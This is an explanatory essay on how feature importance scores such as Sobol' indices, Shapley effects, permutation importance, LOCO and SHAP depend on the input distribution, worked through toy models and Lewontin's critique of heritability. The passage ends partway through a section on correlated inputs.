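# Why Feature Importance Depends on the Input Distribution

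## What an importance score measures and where the input distribution enters

Feature importance methods measure how much each input of a trained prediction model matters to the model's output. Each method returns one number per input, and people usually read the numbers as a ranking. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, list uses such as finding out which inputs need precise measurement, making a "black box" model more transparent, and working out when it could fail. The idea is older than machine learning. Engineers, economists and environmental scientists study their simulations in much the same way and call this sensitivity analysis. *Position Paper* (2023) argues that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and dates the mathematics behind many of the scores to Hoeffding's 1948 work.

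An importance score depends on both the model and the inputs used to compute it. If a lender computes the same score for an unchanged model on last year's applicants and on this year's, income and savings may swap places in the ranking. This can happen without a bug because nearly all definitions of importance scores include an average over some population of inputs.

### A model and its input distribution

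Take a bank that scores loan applicants on their age, income and account balance. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use a case like this, in which the bank turns down a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the account. A very crude model for such a bank would be

score = income + 5 × balance,

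with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The applicant gets 50 + 20 = 70. Age is one of the inputs, but this model ignores it.

The scoring rule is the model f, which takes a row of inputs x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns a number. It is fixed after training. The input distribution P is the joint probability distribution of age, income and balance among the applicants. It describes the spread of each input and how the inputs vary together. Opening a branch in a richer town would change P without changing f.

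### Dependence and interaction

Readers new to the subject often confuse correlation between inputs in the data with interaction between inputs in the model.

Dependence is a statistical relation among the inputs, such as correlation. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have high balances, income and balance are dependent, regardless of the bank's model. Interaction is a property of f. Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output changes with the value of the other. The crude loan model has no interaction, since an extra thousand dollars of balance always adds 5 points. If the bank gave 5 points per thousand to applicants earning under $60,000 and 2 points to everyone else, income and balance would interact. In general, f has no interaction exactly when it can be written as a sum of functions that each take one input, f(x) = g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd).

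Interaction and dependence can each occur without the other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with dependence only. A student's exam points are 4·x1 + 4·x2, where x1 is 1 if the student did the homework and x2 is 1 if the student studied for at least ten hours. Half the students do each, and the two inputs match for 75% of students. The inputs don't interact, because the formula only adds their effects. The variance of the points is 12. Homework alone accounts for 9 of it, and so do study hours alone, because knowing one input helps predict the other.

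The XOR function is the standard example of interaction without dependence. Its inputs are two independent fair coin flips, and it outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use it in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* to show that the two coins together determine the output even though either one alone gives no information about it.

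Whether f contains an interaction depends only on f, but the size of the interaction also depends on how the inputs are related, as König and colleagues point out. In the extreme case, if f = x1·x2 and x2 always equals x1 in the population, then f equals x1², a function of one input, on every row that occurs. Dependence can also lead to interactions during training. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, warn that when training inputs are highly collinear, even an accurate model can contain interactions that the true relationship lacks, because a combination of correlated inputs can stand in for a nonlinear effect of one of them.

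### Whether f uses an input, and how much the input matters

Anyone who can inspect f can determine without any data whether it uses an input at all. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines an input xj as globally null for f if some function of the other inputs gives the same output as f everywhere. Equivalently, changing xj alone never changes the output. This definition does not depend on P. Age is globally null in the crude loan model.

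Even a worst-case importance score, defined as the largest change in f that a change in xj alone can produce, depends on the set of inputs allowed. In the loan model, the largest change from income is 100 points if incomes run from zero to $100,000, and 10,000 points if they run up to $10 million. This score does not depend on how common those inputs are under P. Most scores use an average instead of a maximum, so they depend on the frequencies too.

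The gradient, ∂f/∂xj, involves no averaging and no range, but it still depends on the choice of input, because it gives the rate at which f changes with xj at one point. For f = x1·x2, the gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which is zero wherever x2 is zero, even though f uses x1. Raskutti and colleagues found a similar problem in a classifier of handwritten digits. They drew saliency maps, which shade each pixel by the size of its gradient, for ten images of a zero. The maps were nearly blank for the images that the classifier got right with the highest confidence. The network's output had saturated there, so a tiny change to any pixel made almost no difference.

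A simulation by Friedman and Popescu shows how much importance scores can depend on where in the input space they are computed. They built a target function of 100 inputs, of which only eight have any effect, and set the coefficients so that the eight have roughly equal influence over the whole population. They then fitted one model to noisy data and computed the importance of its inputs in several places. At the single point where every input equals 0.5, x6, x7 and x8 were somewhat more important than the others. Among the 10% of cases with the highest predictions, x1, x2 and x3 dominated, and among the lowest 10%, x4 to x8 did.

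### Scores that divide up the variance of f

The variance-based scores measure how much of the variation in f a person could explain who knew only some of the inputs. Write S for the set of known inputs and xS for their values. The value function is

v(S) = Var( E[f | xS] ).

For the loan model, v({income}) is the variance, across the applicant population, of the average score at each income level. If S is empty, there is only one average, so v is 0. If S contains every input, v is Var(f), the full variance of the output.

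P enters this formula in two places. The inner average is taken over the balances and ages that occur with each income, so it depends on the distribution of the unknown inputs given the known ones, including any dependence among the inputs. The outer variance weights each income level by how often it occurs, so it depends on how income is distributed. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) assumes that x follows "a distribution P chosen by the user". That wording is apt because f does not determine which P is right.

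The first-order index of an input is its value when it is the only one known:

first-order index of xj = v({j}) = Var( E[f | xj] ).

The total index approaches the input from the other side. Write x−j for all the inputs except xj. Fix x−j, measure how much f still varies, and average the result over x−j:

total index of xj = E[ Var(f | x−j) ].

The total index depends on how much xj can still vary under P once the other inputs are known. If age and income together almost determined the balance, the total index of balance would be small, however many points the model gave for it. The variance of f is the sum of the part that x−j explains and the part it leaves unexplained, so the total index also equals v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except xj). This is what xj adds to v when it is revealed last, whereas the first-order index is what it adds when revealed first.

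The Shapley value averages over these and all the orders in between. It comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among the members. With d inputs, the formula is

φj = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before xj. The second is the change in v when xj is added to those inputs. The loan model has three inputs and so six orders. Income comes first in two of them, last in two, after only age in one and after only balance in one, so its four contributions get weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These weights are the same for every model and every population, so P affects the Shapley value only through v. When v is explained variance, as here, statisticians call φj a Shapley effect.

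Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions, which Owen and Prieur restate for inputs. The scores sum to Var(f). Inputs that always add the same amount get the same score. An input that never adds anything gets zero. If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley effects also cannot be negative, since knowing one more input never reduces the variance explained. The drawback is that an exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, which means more than a million sets for 20 inputs.

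The functional ANOVA splits f into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and an interaction term for each group of inputs. When the inputs are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(f). The first-order index of xj is the variance of its separate effect. The total index adds the full variance of every interaction involving xj. The Shapley effect instead adds an equal share of each interaction's variance, so an interaction between two inputs contributes half its variance to each. The Shapley effect therefore lies between the two indices. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show that this ordering can fail when inputs are dependent.

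Many authors, including Iooss and Prieur, divide all these scores by Var(f) to get proportions. This does not change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every input within one population.

### Scores based on prediction error

The variance-based scores depend only on f and P, not on whether the predictions are accurate, so a model that predicts poorly will still give income a high score if its output varies greatly with income. Other methods also use the target y, which is what the model should predict, such as whether the applicant repays, and measure importance as a loss of accuracy.

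Permutation importance is the most familiar of these. Take a data set with known outcomes and compute the model's average error. Shuffle the income column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, run the same model again, and record how much the error rises. Fisher and colleagues give the formal version. Draw two applicants independently from the population, take the income of one and everything else, including the outcome, from the other, and compute the expected error over all such pairs. They divide this by the ordinary error and call the ratio model reliance, so a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. Ewald and colleagues subtract the ordinary error instead:

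permutation importance of xj = E[ L(y, f(x̃j, x−j)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ],

where L is the loss and x̃j is the value taken from someone else. For a fixed model and population the ratio and the difference rank the inputs identically.

Permutation importance depends on P through both the replacement values, which come from the overall distribution of xj, and the rows that receive them. Shuffling income preserves its distribution but breaks its link to every other variable. If income and balance are strongly correlated, many shuffled rows will not resemble any real applicant, and the score will depend on f's predictions for them.

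LOCO, short for leave-one-covariate-out, avoids those artificial rows by training again. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, delete the column of xj from the training data, refit the model on what remains, and measure the increase in prediction error on new cases:

LOCO of xj = E[ L(y, f−j(x−j)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ],

where f−j is the refitted model. P comes in at the evaluation, as before, and also at the refitting. If balance is a good guide to income, the new model will put more weight on balance and lose little accuracy, so income will get a low LOCO score even if the original model gave it a large coefficient. LOCO is therefore not a score for f alone. It compares f with a second model, and the result depends on what the learning method is able to fit. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with y = x1² and a second input x2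 that is also x1². A linear model predicts y perfectly from x2. Take x2 away and a linear model does badly, though x1 still determines y completely; a more flexible learner would lose nothing.

Whether a method keeps the model fixed or refits it can change how it ranks features in practice. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records. The model explains 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 in the top six, but in different orders.

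König and colleagues show that LOCO, an error-based score, equals the variance-based total index, v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except xj), if f is the best possible predictor under squared error and the refitted model is the best possible without xj. This equality no longer holds for imperfect models. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to predictive performance and compare the result with Shapley effects for the function itself. The two differ except in a special case.

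### One prediction or a whole population

All the scores in the last two sections are global: they describe a model across a population. The applicant with the score of 70 probably wants something local, an account of that one prediction. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for this. It uses the same Shapley formula with a different value function, the expected output for someone who shares the applicant's known inputs:

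v(S) = E[ f | xS = the applicant's values ].

The resulting numbers sum to the applicant's score minus the average score. They can be negative, unlike Shapley effects.

Suppose income and balance are independent, and applicants on average earn $60,000 and hold $6,000. The average score is 90, and SHAP divides the applicant's shortfall of 20 into −10 for income (50 against 60) and −10 for balance (5 × 4 against 5 × 6). If applicants instead earn $45,000 and hold $3,000 on average, the average score is 60, and income and balance each get +5. Both signs flip even though the applicant and the model are the same. A local importance score therefore also depends on a distribution, because SHAP uses other people's data to fill in the features it treats as unknown. Researchers disagree about whether to draw those values from everyone or only from people who resemble the applicant.

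Analysts often average absolute SHAP values over many rows to get a global ranking of features. The ranking then depends on P a second time, through the choice of rows.

### When the scores agree

A simple example is f = x1 + x2, with independent inputs that each have variance 1. Someone who knows x1 but not x2 would predict x1 plus the average of x2. The average is a constant, so v({1}) = Var(x1) = 1. By symmetry v({2}) = 1, and with both inputs known, v({1, 2}) = Var(x1 + x2) = 2.

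The first-order index of x1 is therefore 1, and its total index is 2 − 1 = 1. Its Shapley effect is the average of what x1 adds when it comes first and when it comes second, ½ × [(1 − 0) + (2 − 1)] = 1. The same values hold for x2, so each input accounts for half the variance on all three measures. If y is f plus independent noise, LOCO with squared error and an ideal refit also gives 1 for each input. Permutation importance gives 2 for each, because the difference between an input's true value and its shuffled replacement has variance 1 + 1.

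More generally, for f = β1·x1 + ... + βd·xd with independent inputs, Owen and Prieur give the Shapley effect of xj as βj²σj², where σj² is the variance of xj. Both indices reduce to the same expression. The coefficient βj comes from the model, and σj² comes from the population.

This agreement requires both independent inputs and no interaction between them. The table gives the scores of x1 in four cases, all with standard normal inputs; x2 has the same scores by symmetry. The rows with correlation but no interaction follow from the formulas of Iooss and Prieur.

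| Model and inputs | Var(f) | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2, independent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1·x2, independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2, correlation 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2, correlation 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

In the second row, x1 explains none of the variance on its own but all of it in combination with x2, so the first-order index is 0 and the total index is the whole variance. In the third row, the first-order index is larger than the total index. Knowing x1 also provides a good deal of information about x2, which raises the first-order index, and x1 adds less once x2 is known, which lowers the total index.

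The last row is an example from König and colleagues. The inputs are correlated and they interact, yet the three scores agree exactly, because the coefficient √6 makes the gain from the interaction cancel the redundancy from the correlation. The scores always agree when the inputs are independent and do not interact, but their agreement does not imply that the inputs are independent or that the model is a simple sum.

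## Independent inputs: how spread, typical values and interaction change the ranking

With f = x1 + x2 and independent inputs, each input accounted for half the variance on every score, but only because both had variance 1. If x2 had varied more than x1, it would have ranked first on every score. The examples below keep each model fixed and change the distribution of its inputs. The inputs are always independent, so correlation causes none of the reversals.

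With two independent inputs, the functional ANOVA has four terms:

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

The definitions appear in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018). Sobol' indices are the first-order and total indices divided by Var(f). The constant f0 is E[f], and the separate effects of x1 and x2 are f1 = E[f | x1] − f0 and f2 = E[f | x2] − f0. The interaction f12 is the remainder, f − f0 − f1 − f2. The variances of f1, f2 and f12 add up to Var(f), and each term's share is its variance divided by Var(f). Because the terms are computed from averages over P, changing P changes f1, f2 and f12, although together with f0 they still add up to the same f.

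### Spread

Suppose f = 2x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 have means m1 and m2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2. Someone who knows only x1 predicts 2x1 + m2, so f1 = 2(x1 − m1), which has variance 4σ1². Similarly, f2 = x2 − m2, which has variance σ2². The interaction term f12 is zero.

If both standard deviations are 1, the variance of f is 4 + 1 = 5, and x1 accounts for 80% of it and x2 for 20%. If σ2 rises to 3, the variance is 4 + 9 = 13, and the shares become 31% and 69%. The two inputs tie when σ2 is twice σ1.

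The same thing can happen in the crude loan model, income + 5 × balance. Suppose the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and $3,000 for balance. Working in thousands of dollars, income contributes 20² = 400 to the variance of the score and balance contributes (5 × 3)² = 225, so income ranks first with 64% of the variance. Among applicants whose incomes are more alike, with a standard deviation of $10,000, income contributes only 100 and balance ranks first with 69%.

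The coefficients alone therefore don't give a ranking. They also depend on the units. If the bank recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the standard deviation of income would be a thousand times larger and its coefficient a thousand times smaller. Owen and Prieur point out that the importance βj²σj² stays the same, as it should.

The shares do not depend on the means m1 and m2. Raising everyone's x1 by 50 raises every output by 100 and leaves the variance unchanged. This holds for linear models, but in other additive models the means can matter. If f = g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd) with independent inputs, Owen and Prieur give the Shapley effect of xj as Var(gj(xj)). When gj is curved, moving xj to a steeper part of the curve increases this variance. Take f = x1² + 2x2, where x1 is normal and both inputs have variance 1. The contribution of x2 is 4 and that of x1 is 2 + 4m1²,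 so raising m1 from 0 to 1 increases the contribution of x1 from 2 to 6 and moves it from second place to first.

### Typical values

Now take f = x1·x2, with each input having variance 1. Write x1 = m1 + z1 and x2 = m2 + z2, where z1 and z2 are the deviations from the means. Multiplying out gives

f = m1·m2 + m2·z1 + m1·z2 + z1·z2.

These are the four ANOVA terms in order. The deviations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the last three terms have variances m2², m1² and 1, and

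Var(f) = m1² + m2² + 1.

The mean of x2 has become the coefficient of x1, and the mean of x1 has become the coefficient of x2. For example, if f is the area of a rectangle that is typically 1 wide and 3 long, an extra unit of width adds a strip about 3 long, but an extra unit of length adds a strip only about 1 wide. Differences in width therefore matter more to the area.

When x1 has mean 1 and x2 has mean 3, the output variance is 11. x1 alone explains 9/11 of it, x2 alone explains 1/11, and their interaction explains the remaining 1/11. Swapping the means swaps the two inputs' shares, even though the variance of each input stays the same.

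| m1 | m2 | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Shapley effect of x1 | Shapley effect of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 9% | 9% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 1 | 9% | 82% | 9% | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 47% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the product from the previous section's table, where neither input explains anything alone. For example, if x1 is 2, f is 2·x2, which still averages zero. In the fourth row, x2 explains nothing alone even though its mean is 3, because it multiplies something that averages zero.

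The interaction share in the table ranges from 5% to 100% for the same formula. A small interaction share in one population is therefore weak evidence that the inputs combine additively. When both inputs have a mean of 3, an additive approximation captures 95% of the variance of a pure product.

If the variances can differ too, x1 contributes m2²σ1² and x2 contributes m1²σ2². When neither mean is zero, x1 ranks first if σ1/|m1| is larger than σ2/|m2|. So the ranking for a product depends on each input's spread relative to its mean.

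### How Shapley effects split an interaction

The Shapley effects in the first row of the table are 9.5/11 and 1.5/11, because each input gets half of the interaction's variance on top of what it explains alone. That variance is added to v only once both inputs are known, so it goes to whichever input comes second, and each input comes second in half of the orders.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. An interaction among k independent inputs adds to v only when the last of the k is revealed, and each of them is last in 1/k of the orders. If σu² is the variance of the ANOVA term for the group u, and |u| is the number of inputs in it, then

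φj = Σ over groups u containing j of σu² / |u|.

Owen and Prieur state this equal division as a theorem for independent inputs, and Iooss and Prieur call it an "equitable principle". It is a rule for sharing credit that follows from treating the members of an interaction symmetrically. Nothing in f = x1·x2 implies that half of z1·z2 belongs to x1.

All three variance-based scores rank two inputs in the same order. Owen and Prieur's two-input formula is φ1 = ½ × [Var(f) + v({1}) − v({2})], which here gives ½ × (11 + 9 − 1) = 9.5. Subtracting the matching formula for φ2 leaves v({1}) − v({2}), which is also the difference between the total indices. Any reversal in the ranking must therefore come from the distribution.

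With three inputs, first-order indices, Shapley effects and total indices can give different rankings. For f = x1·x2 + 0.8·x3, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, x3 contributes 0.64 to the variance under all three measures. x1 and x2 each have a first-order index of 0, a Shapley effect of 0.5 and a total index of 1. So x3 ranks first by first-order index and Shapley effect, but last by total index.

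### Rarity

Many models contain rules that apply only when two conditions both hold. Let f = 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and f = 0 otherwise. This is again the product of x1 and x2, but each input is now 0 or 1, so its mean is the probability that its condition holds. Call these probabilities p1 and p2.

Suppose p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.9. Both inputs have variance 0.09, and the AND rule treats them identically, but x1 explains far more of the output's variance. The output is 1 with probability 0.09, so its variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819. The prediction from x1 alone is 0.9·x1, which has variance 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.0729, or 89% of the total. The prediction from x2 alone is 0.1·x2, which has variance 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, or 1.1%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.0081, or 9.9%.

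In general, x1 alone explains p2²·p1(1 − p1) of the variance, and x2 alone explains p1²·p2(1 − p2). Dividing both by p1·p2 leaves p2(1 − p1) and p1(1 − p2). The first is larger exactly when p2 > p1, so the rarer condition always ranks first.

A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, yet people usually say that the match caused it. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, models fire as an AND of the two, with matches rare and oxygen common. Pearl's measure is the probability of sufficiency: in a situation with no fire and no match, how likely is it that striking a match would start one? That is the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1. The same question about adding oxygen gives the probability that somebody has struck a match, which is close to 0. This is a different quantity from a share of variance, because it concerns what would happen under a change, but it puts the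 match first for the same reason. In a workshop where a welding arc burns all day under a shield of inert gas, oxygen would be the rare condition and would rank first on both measures. (Dividing up the output for one particular fire is a separate calculation.)

The limiting case is a condition that never varies. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, retell an example about yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both a particular set of genes and a diet of yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one of them, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait depends on diet. Each farmer is right about their own flock. In the notation above, p = 1 for diet in the first flock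 and p = 1 for genes in the second, so the other input accounts for all the variance in each.

Rothman and Greenland also show what happens if nobody divides an interaction. They give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of every 12 (67%) would not have occurred without drinking. The shares attributed to smoking and drinking add up to more than 100% because many cases needed both, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate such cases to one cause or the other. Shapley effects always sum to the whole variance because they adopt the rule of splitting each interaction equally among its inputs.

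The ranking also reverses for the cancer rates, where smoking multiplies the rate by 4 and drinking multiplies it by 3. If half of a population smokes and half drinks, independently, smoking alone accounts for 51% of the variance in risk and drinking alone for 36%. If 90% smoke and half drink, the shares are 18% and 77%. Smoking quadruples the risk in both populations, but smoking status varies less in the second because most people smoke.

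### What a reversal requires

In an additive model with independent inputs, the variance that xj contributes depends only on the distribution of xj. The ranking can reverse only if the spread of some gj(xj) changes, which in a linear model means the spread of xj itself. If x1 and x2 interact, the contribution of x1 also depends on the distribution of x2. In the product model, moving the mean of x2 from 3 to 0.5 while m1 stays at 1 reduces the variance that x1 explains alone from 9 to 0.25, below the 1 that x2 explains. Checking only whether the distribution of x1 has changed would not reveal this drop.

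Analysts of simulations face this problem regularly because they have to choose the input distributions. Hart and Gremaud write that analysts often have only an uncertain estimate of each input, and perhaps some loose bounds, and put a symmetric distribution around the estimate. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) measured how much such choices matter for WARM, a model of rice growth. They generated many sets of parameter distributions to imitate the differences that could arise if analysts used different published sources, then computed Sobol' indices for each set. The two most important parameters swapped places in 22% of cases. The choice of distribution mattered most for parameters with non-linear effects or interactions, as expected from the formulas above.

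Hart and Gremaud offer a check for independent inputs that needs no new model runs. Their method computes how fast an index changes as each input's density changes, and finds the small change in the densities that would shift the index most. It then reweights the existing runs to estimate the index under the altered distribution. Because it can only reweight points already sampled, the estimates become noisy if the new distribution puts much of its weight where there are few runs. Hart and Gremaud suggest stopping when the estimates' standard deviation has grown by half.

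### Lewontin's argument about genes and environment

Geneticists argued about this dependence long before anyone computed importance scores for trained models. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Genotype and environment are the inputs, and the trait is the output. The best-known criticism of heritability is a 1974 essay by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*.

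The 1974 essay most immediately criticised how people used heritability in the debate over IQ. Shen and Feldman (2022) describe the background in *Diversity and its causes*. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high estimated heritability of IQ among white people that the average IQ difference between black and white Americans was largely genetic. Lewontin replied in 1970 that this doesn't follow, because all the variation within each of two populations can be genetic even when the difference between them is entirely environmental. The 1974 essay made a more general argument about analysing causes through variance.

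Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so the question of how many inches of a man's height come from his genes has no answer. Geneticists had instead asked how much of the *variation* in height goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objects that the answer is "a local analysis", which depends on which genotypes and environments the population happens to contain. Genetic variance may be small because genes have little effect on the trait, or because everyone in the population carries the same genes, even if those genes have a strong effect.

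Lewontin wanted to study the norm of reaction, a table or diagram giving the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The diagram is a plot of f, with the environment, say temperature, on the horizontal axis, the trait on the vertical axis, and one line per genotype. Genotype and environment interact unless the lines are parallel. The plot does not show the distribution of the population, which is how many individuals are on each line and at which temperatures.

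In one of Lewontin's diagrams, the lines for two genotypes both rise with temperature and cross in the middle. Over the full range the genotypes have the same average, so genotype has no overall effect. In a population that lives mostly at low temperatures, one genotype is consistently better, and an analysis of variance shows a strong genetic effect with almost no interaction. In a second diagram, one genotype is always better, but its line rises while the other falls. The following numbers have the pattern in the second diagram.

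| | Cold | Hot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genotype G1 | 6 | 8 |
| Genotype G2 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose half the individuals of each genotype live in the cold and half in the heat. If the genotypes are equally common, the average trait is 5.5 at both temperatures, so temperature alone explains none of the variance. Genotype explains 69% and the interaction 31%. If 95% of the population is G1, the average is 5.95 in the cold and 7.75 in the heat. Temperature then explains 57% of the variance, genotype 30% and the interaction 13%. The trait values in the table are the same in both cases, so the ranking of genotype and temperature reversed only because G2 became rare.

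The example also supports Lewontin's surprising claim that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. With equal numbers of G1 and G2, the variance of the trait is 3.25. It rises to 6.25 if everyone is kept hot and falls to 0.25 if everyone is kept cold. The total index of genotype is the average of those last two figures, 3.25, so it doesn't predict the variance in either environment.

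Lewontin makes an exception for parallel lines, where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and an analysis of variance can recover it whatever the population. But the shares of variance still depend on the population. In the model 2x1 + x2, which has parallel lines, they changed from 80% and 20% to 31% and 69%.

In 1974 there was little evidence on how often real norms of reaction are parallel. Lewontin plotted older data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few strains did badly at every temperature, but most varied with temperature, and many of the lines crossed. According to Shen and Feldman, Lewontin and Anand Gupta later measured bristle numbers in the same species and again found that temperature affected different strains differently. Nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits,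 since that would mean raising the same genotype in many environments. Lewontin concluded that researchers should stop their endless search for better ways to estimate quantities he considered useless.

### Replies from defenders of variance partitioning

Defenders mostly accept that the shares are local but deny that this makes them useless. Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, calls the difficulties "greatly exaggerated". The fullest reply here is Egeland's (2023) *Heritability and Etiology*, which argues that a result can hold for only one population and still give causal information about that population. Doctors, for example, know that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied the relation under every possible condition, and they often know that something is a cause before they know its mechanism. Egeland adds that how far a heritability estimate applies to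 other populations is an empirical question. Studies have found high heritability of general intelligence in several countries, and few reported interactions between genes and environment have been replicated.

This is a good answer to the claim that variance shares give no information about causes, but it gives much weaker support for applying a ranking from one population to another. The estimated shares were similar in several countries, which could be because the genes act in the same way or because the mixes of genotypes and environments were alike. Shen and Feldman think Lewontin's criticism still applies, and point to recent evidence that polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants, are specific to populations.

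*Heritability, causal influence and locality* (Bourrat, 2019) takes a position between the two. It accepts the locality problem but argues that the problem isn't unique to heritability, so anyone who rejects heritability on this ground should also reject many ordinary causal claims in biology and the social sciences. The remedy is to state the population along with the claim. That seems right for importance scores too. The claim "x1 explains 82% of the variance when the means are 1 and 3" is true of the product model, even though x1 explains only 9% when the means are swapped.

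Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, agrees that lines with different slopes can make it impossible to extrapolate a ranking. But he objects that a diagram with temperature on its axis makes it look as though the environmental part of the variance corresponds to some factor that one could measure and vary. In human genetics, researchers usually don't know what that factor is, and cannot set it as a fruit-fly geneticist can. A trained model is closer to the fruit-fly experiments, because its inputs have names and values, and anyone with access to f can hold one input fixed, vary another and plot the lines.

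## Correlated inputs: how dependence changes the ranking in an additive model

When the model is additive and its inputs are independent, an input's importance depends only on its own term in f. Grömping, a statistician who studies relative importance in linear regression, writes that the question of importance has "a simple and unique answer" when inputs are uncorrelated. Inputs in observational data are usually correlated, and different importance scores then give different answers. Correlation can move an input from first place to last in the ranking even if the model and each input's own distribution stay the same.

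The main example in this section is

f = x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3.

Each input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. x1 and x2 have correlation r, and x3 is independent of both. The model has no interactions. When r = 0, x1 and x2 each contribute 1 to the variance of f and x3 contributes 0.5² = 0.25, so x3 ranks last.

### Deriving the scores

The variance-based scores of x3 are all 0.25 at every r, because x3 gives no information about x1 or x2. The scores of x1 and x2 are equal by symmetry, so we only need to compute those of x1.

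Take someone who knows x1 and nothing else. Among cases with a given x1, the average of x2 is r·x1, so the best prediction of f is x1 + r·x1 = (1 + r)·x1. The variance of this prediction is

first-order index of x1 = (1 + r)².

Someone who already knows x2 and x3 is uncertain only about x1, which still varies around r·x2 with variance 1 − r². Since x1 has a coefficient of 1,

total index of x1 = 1 − r².

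In half of the orders x1 comes before x2 and adds (1 + r)². In the other half it comes after x2 and adds 1 − r². The position of x3 makes no difference, so

Shapley effect of x1 = ½ × [(1 + r)² + (1 − r²)] = 1 + r.

Iooss and Prieur derive the general formulas for two normal inputs in a linear model. Write b1 for the coefficient of x1 times its standard deviation, and b2 for the same product for x2. Then, for x1,

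first-order index = (b1 + r·b2)²

total index = b1²·(1 − r²)

Shapley effect = b1²·(1 − r²/2) + r·b1·b2 + b2²·r²/2.

Swapping b1 and b2 gives the formulas for x2. If r = 0, all three formulas for x1 reduce to b1², the value for independent inputs. Otherwise the first-order index and the Shapley effect of x1 depend partly on the coefficient of x2, while the total index depends only on r and x1's own coefficient.

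The table gives the scores of x1, not divided by Var(f), at five correlations. The last column is permutation importance under squared error, assuming the target y is f plus independent noise.

| | Var(f) | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, r = 0.9 | 4.05 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 2 |
| x1, r = 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
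| x1, r = 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, r = −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x1, r = −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 2 |
| x3, every r | as above | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

x1 drops below x3 on the first-order index when r is below −0.5, and on the Shapley effect when r is below −0.75. On the total index it drops below x3 when r is beyond about 0.87 in either direction. On permutation importance it never does. At r = 0.9 the scores disagree badly, because x1 is 14 times as important as x3 by the first-order index and less important than x3 by the total index.

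### Positive correlation makes each input replaceable

At r = 0.9, x1 and x2 carry much the same information about f, so each explains most of the variation in f on its own but adds little once the other is known.

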